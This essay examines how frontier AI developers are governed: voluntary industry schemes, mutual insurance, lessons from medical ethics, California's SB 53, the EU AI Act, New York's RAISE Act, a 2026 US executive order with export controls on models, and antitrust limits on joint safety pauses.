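In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from nuclear power and aviation. They argue that voluntary schemes can play an important role in AI because companies have expertise and resources to contribute. Although they are fairly hopeful about such schemes, they also see a role for governments, making two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum.

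Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably hurt the rest. But AI developers compete much harder. In the 1980s a power company in Ohio did not lose customers to one in Georgia, so it could share what it had learned about a faulty valve with little risk to its business. An AI developer that explains how it fixed a dangerous behaviour may also reveal how it trains its models. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic illustrates this difficulty. The Forum also has no inspectors like INPO's, and no agency with the expertise and legal powers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs it.

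Insurance might replace some of this legal backing. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout proposes that a few major developers insure each other against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual. Suppose that five developers own one equally, and that it covers up to $10 billion of damage. If one developer's model causes a disaster on that scale, the other four lose $2 billion each, so they have a strong interest in inspecting the model beforehand. If inspectors put the yearly chance of such a disaster at 2% for a careless developer and 0.5% for a careful one, fair annual premiums would be $200 million and $50 million. The careless developer would therefore pay $150 million more each year, even if no disaster occurred.

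Nobody knows whether the right figure is 2%, 0.5% or something else. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and dealt with it partly by modelling how accidents happen, but engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier model. Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for part of the damage. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover. His proposal is therefore another form of self-regulation that needs a law to get started.

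### What doctors have that developers lack

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and many had settled on principles close to those of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that this resemblance gave AI ethics more credibility than it deserved, because AI development lacked four things that make a professional code work in medicine.

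Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed atrocities by Nazi doctors. Medicine's third advantage is a set of tested methods, such as ethics committees, for turning a principle like "avoid harm" into a decision about a particular patient.

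Medicine's last advantage is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The main associations of computing professionals can only expel a member, who can still work in the field. Mittelstadt cites a study in which one such association's code had little effect on software engineers' decisions, and a review of many studies which found that a code changes behaviour only if an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it.

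His first point still applies to AI companies in 2026. A doctor whose manager wants to hide a risk from a patient can refuse and cite a duty that a licensing board will enforce. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed could appeal only to the norms they said the company had followed at the time, and no professional body could reinstate them.

Norms have developed since 2019, although most are no more than three years old. Leading companies now publish safety frameworks with similar elements, and some let outsiders test their models. The methods are still poor by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies could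 therefore improve a great deal by copying others, but large gaps would remain.

Mittelstadt's comparison with doctors probably sets too high a standard, though. Medical editors did not share drug companies' aims or license anyone, but they got the companies to register their trials because the companies wanted to publish. A body that can withhold something valuable does not need a common professional culture. However, his fourth point is hard to answer when there is neither a gatekeeper nor a legal penalty. The law is also what has changed most for AI since he wrote, because several governments have made some of the AI companies' promises compulsory.

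### Promises that became legal duties

California acted first among US states. In September 2024 its governor vetoed an AI bill and then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their models, outsiders would check their claims, and the law would protect employees who reported problems. Three months later the governor signed SB 53, which was less strict than the bill he had vetoed.

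SB 53 places its strictest duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic risk. The revenue threshold spares small firms from these duties, which partly answers a worry RAND raises that strict security rules could keep new companies out.

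The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies and others, explains in detail how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it meets the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. This arrangement resembles the co-regulation of Australian broadcasters.

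New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
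| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

California's $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The fine alone will hardly deter such a company, although a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. That could outweigh the gain from releasing a model a week early without proper tests, but only if the company thinks it will probably get caught.

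California's law also lets each company write the rule it must follow. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The law required only that Anthropic publish the change and give its reasons within 30 days. This is better than letting a company change its framework quietly, but companies can still drop promises that become inconvenient.

Another weakness is that a company can give itself a legal defence by drafting its framework loosely, whereas a medical journal would not let authors decide what its registration rule meant. In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards because the company had rated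 the model's cybersecurity capability as High. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

The European code leaves companies less freedom because they do not write it alone. It also generally calls for outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, whereas California's law requires no independent audit, despite the experts' advice to verify. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* judged that companies' safety practices still fell below the code's standard and that companies lacked independent oversight and measurable thresholds, among other things. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone then. It has now had that power for four months, which is too short a time to tell how willingly it will use it.

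The same reviewers noted that Chinese developers have stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some measures, because Chinese law requires them to label AI-made content and report incidents. However, no Chinese company ranked in the top three overall. Legal duties seem to raise minimum standards without necessarily producing the most careful companies.

### A voluntary framework and a ban

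On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also told them to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered and, if so, let the government examine it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says the government would have up to 30 days for this, compared with 90 in a leaked draft.

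The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have authorised one without a statute, and courts would have blocked an attempt.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all users, presumably because the company could not reliably tell which ones were foreign. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules were a strained basis for the decision, partly because the administration had repealed a rule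 that would have covered AI models' weights.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events add up to licensing. He grants that no single step creates a licence, but a company that has watched the government take a rival's product off the market will treat the next request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), so the view is not just partisan.

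Conner is right about the effect. OpenAI wanted to release a model, the government asked it to wait, and it waited until the government agreed. A formal licensing system would have produced the same sequence, except that OpenAI would have known the criteria and could have appealed. He repeated the argument in Lawfare in October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain information about it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release any.

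Self-regulation works less well when the government keeps the rules behind it secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its rules, so nuclear operators know what INPO is helping them avoid. An AI developer that does not know the government's threshold cannot design a model to stay below it, and may suspect that the penalty depends on something other than safety. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of its models, and the commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the export controls were a way to hurt the company.

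Whether or not that is true, the suspicion weakens deterrence, as false accusations by a journal do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the government would block a dangerous model, but also a 40% chance that it would block a safe one if it were on bad terms with the developer. Making the model safe would then reduce the chance of a block by only 20 percentage points, and the developer might do better to spend the money on lobbying.

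The government does need some way to stop a dangerous release. Conner accepts this and asks Congress for a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The order may even have laid groundwork for licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, observes that a proper licensing system would need a government test for dangerous abilities, which the order creates.

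### When safety looks like collusion

Antitrust law can also stop companies from regulating themselves. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four car makers agreed to sell fewer cars next year, they would be breaking the law even if they said it was for the climate. If four AI developers agreed to release no new models for six months, their customers would similarly get less than they would have if the developers had kept competing.

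Good motives are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers ethics code that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let an association restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

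Private penalties for breaking a common code are risky too. King and Lenox mention antitrust law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a developer for releasing a model too early, the developer could claim that its rivals had conspired to punish it for competing.

The question reached the courts in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. They will have to show that the companies agreed on something, not just that their leaders held similar opinions. They may also struggle to show that anyone slowed down, since METR later estimated that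 Anthropic was speeding up.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise its executives to stop discussing safety with rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

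Guidance is probably enough for much of what developers want to do together. They could share reports of dangerous behaviour or develop a common test for biological risks, with each company deciding separately what to do about the results. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. An exemption broad enough to cover a joint pause would be riskier for the public, because the largest developers could use it to protect themselves from competition. For example, they might agree on a safety test that costs $100 million, more than a new rival could afford.

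But guidance would not make a joint pause safe for the companies, because a private plaintiff can sue even if the Justice Department has no objection. If a pause is ever necessary, the simplest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at the same threshold, because the companies would then not have to agree with each other.

In principle, journals run an antitrust risk when they set common rules. When eleven medical journals announced in 2004 that they would all refuse to publish unregistered trials, they were competitors jointly refusing to deal with certain authors. In 2024 the neuroscientist Lucina Uddin brought an antitrust suit against six large publishers, alleging among other things that they had colluded to leave peer reviewers unpaid and to stop authors from submitting a paper to several journals at once. Most editors would call the rule against simultaneous submission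 ordinary publication ethics.

The registration rule was much safer legally than a joint pause would be. Any company could comply by filling in a form, and the journals did not agree to publish fewer papers or profit from the rule. A shared requirement that developers publish test results before releasing a model would have similar advantages, provided that any competent company could run the tests. Journals and conferences should be more careful about sharing penalties. ICML may pass the names of people who break its rules to other venues, and if those venues all refused an author because of one conference's finding, that author would have better grounds to complain of a boycott than a drug company did in 2004.
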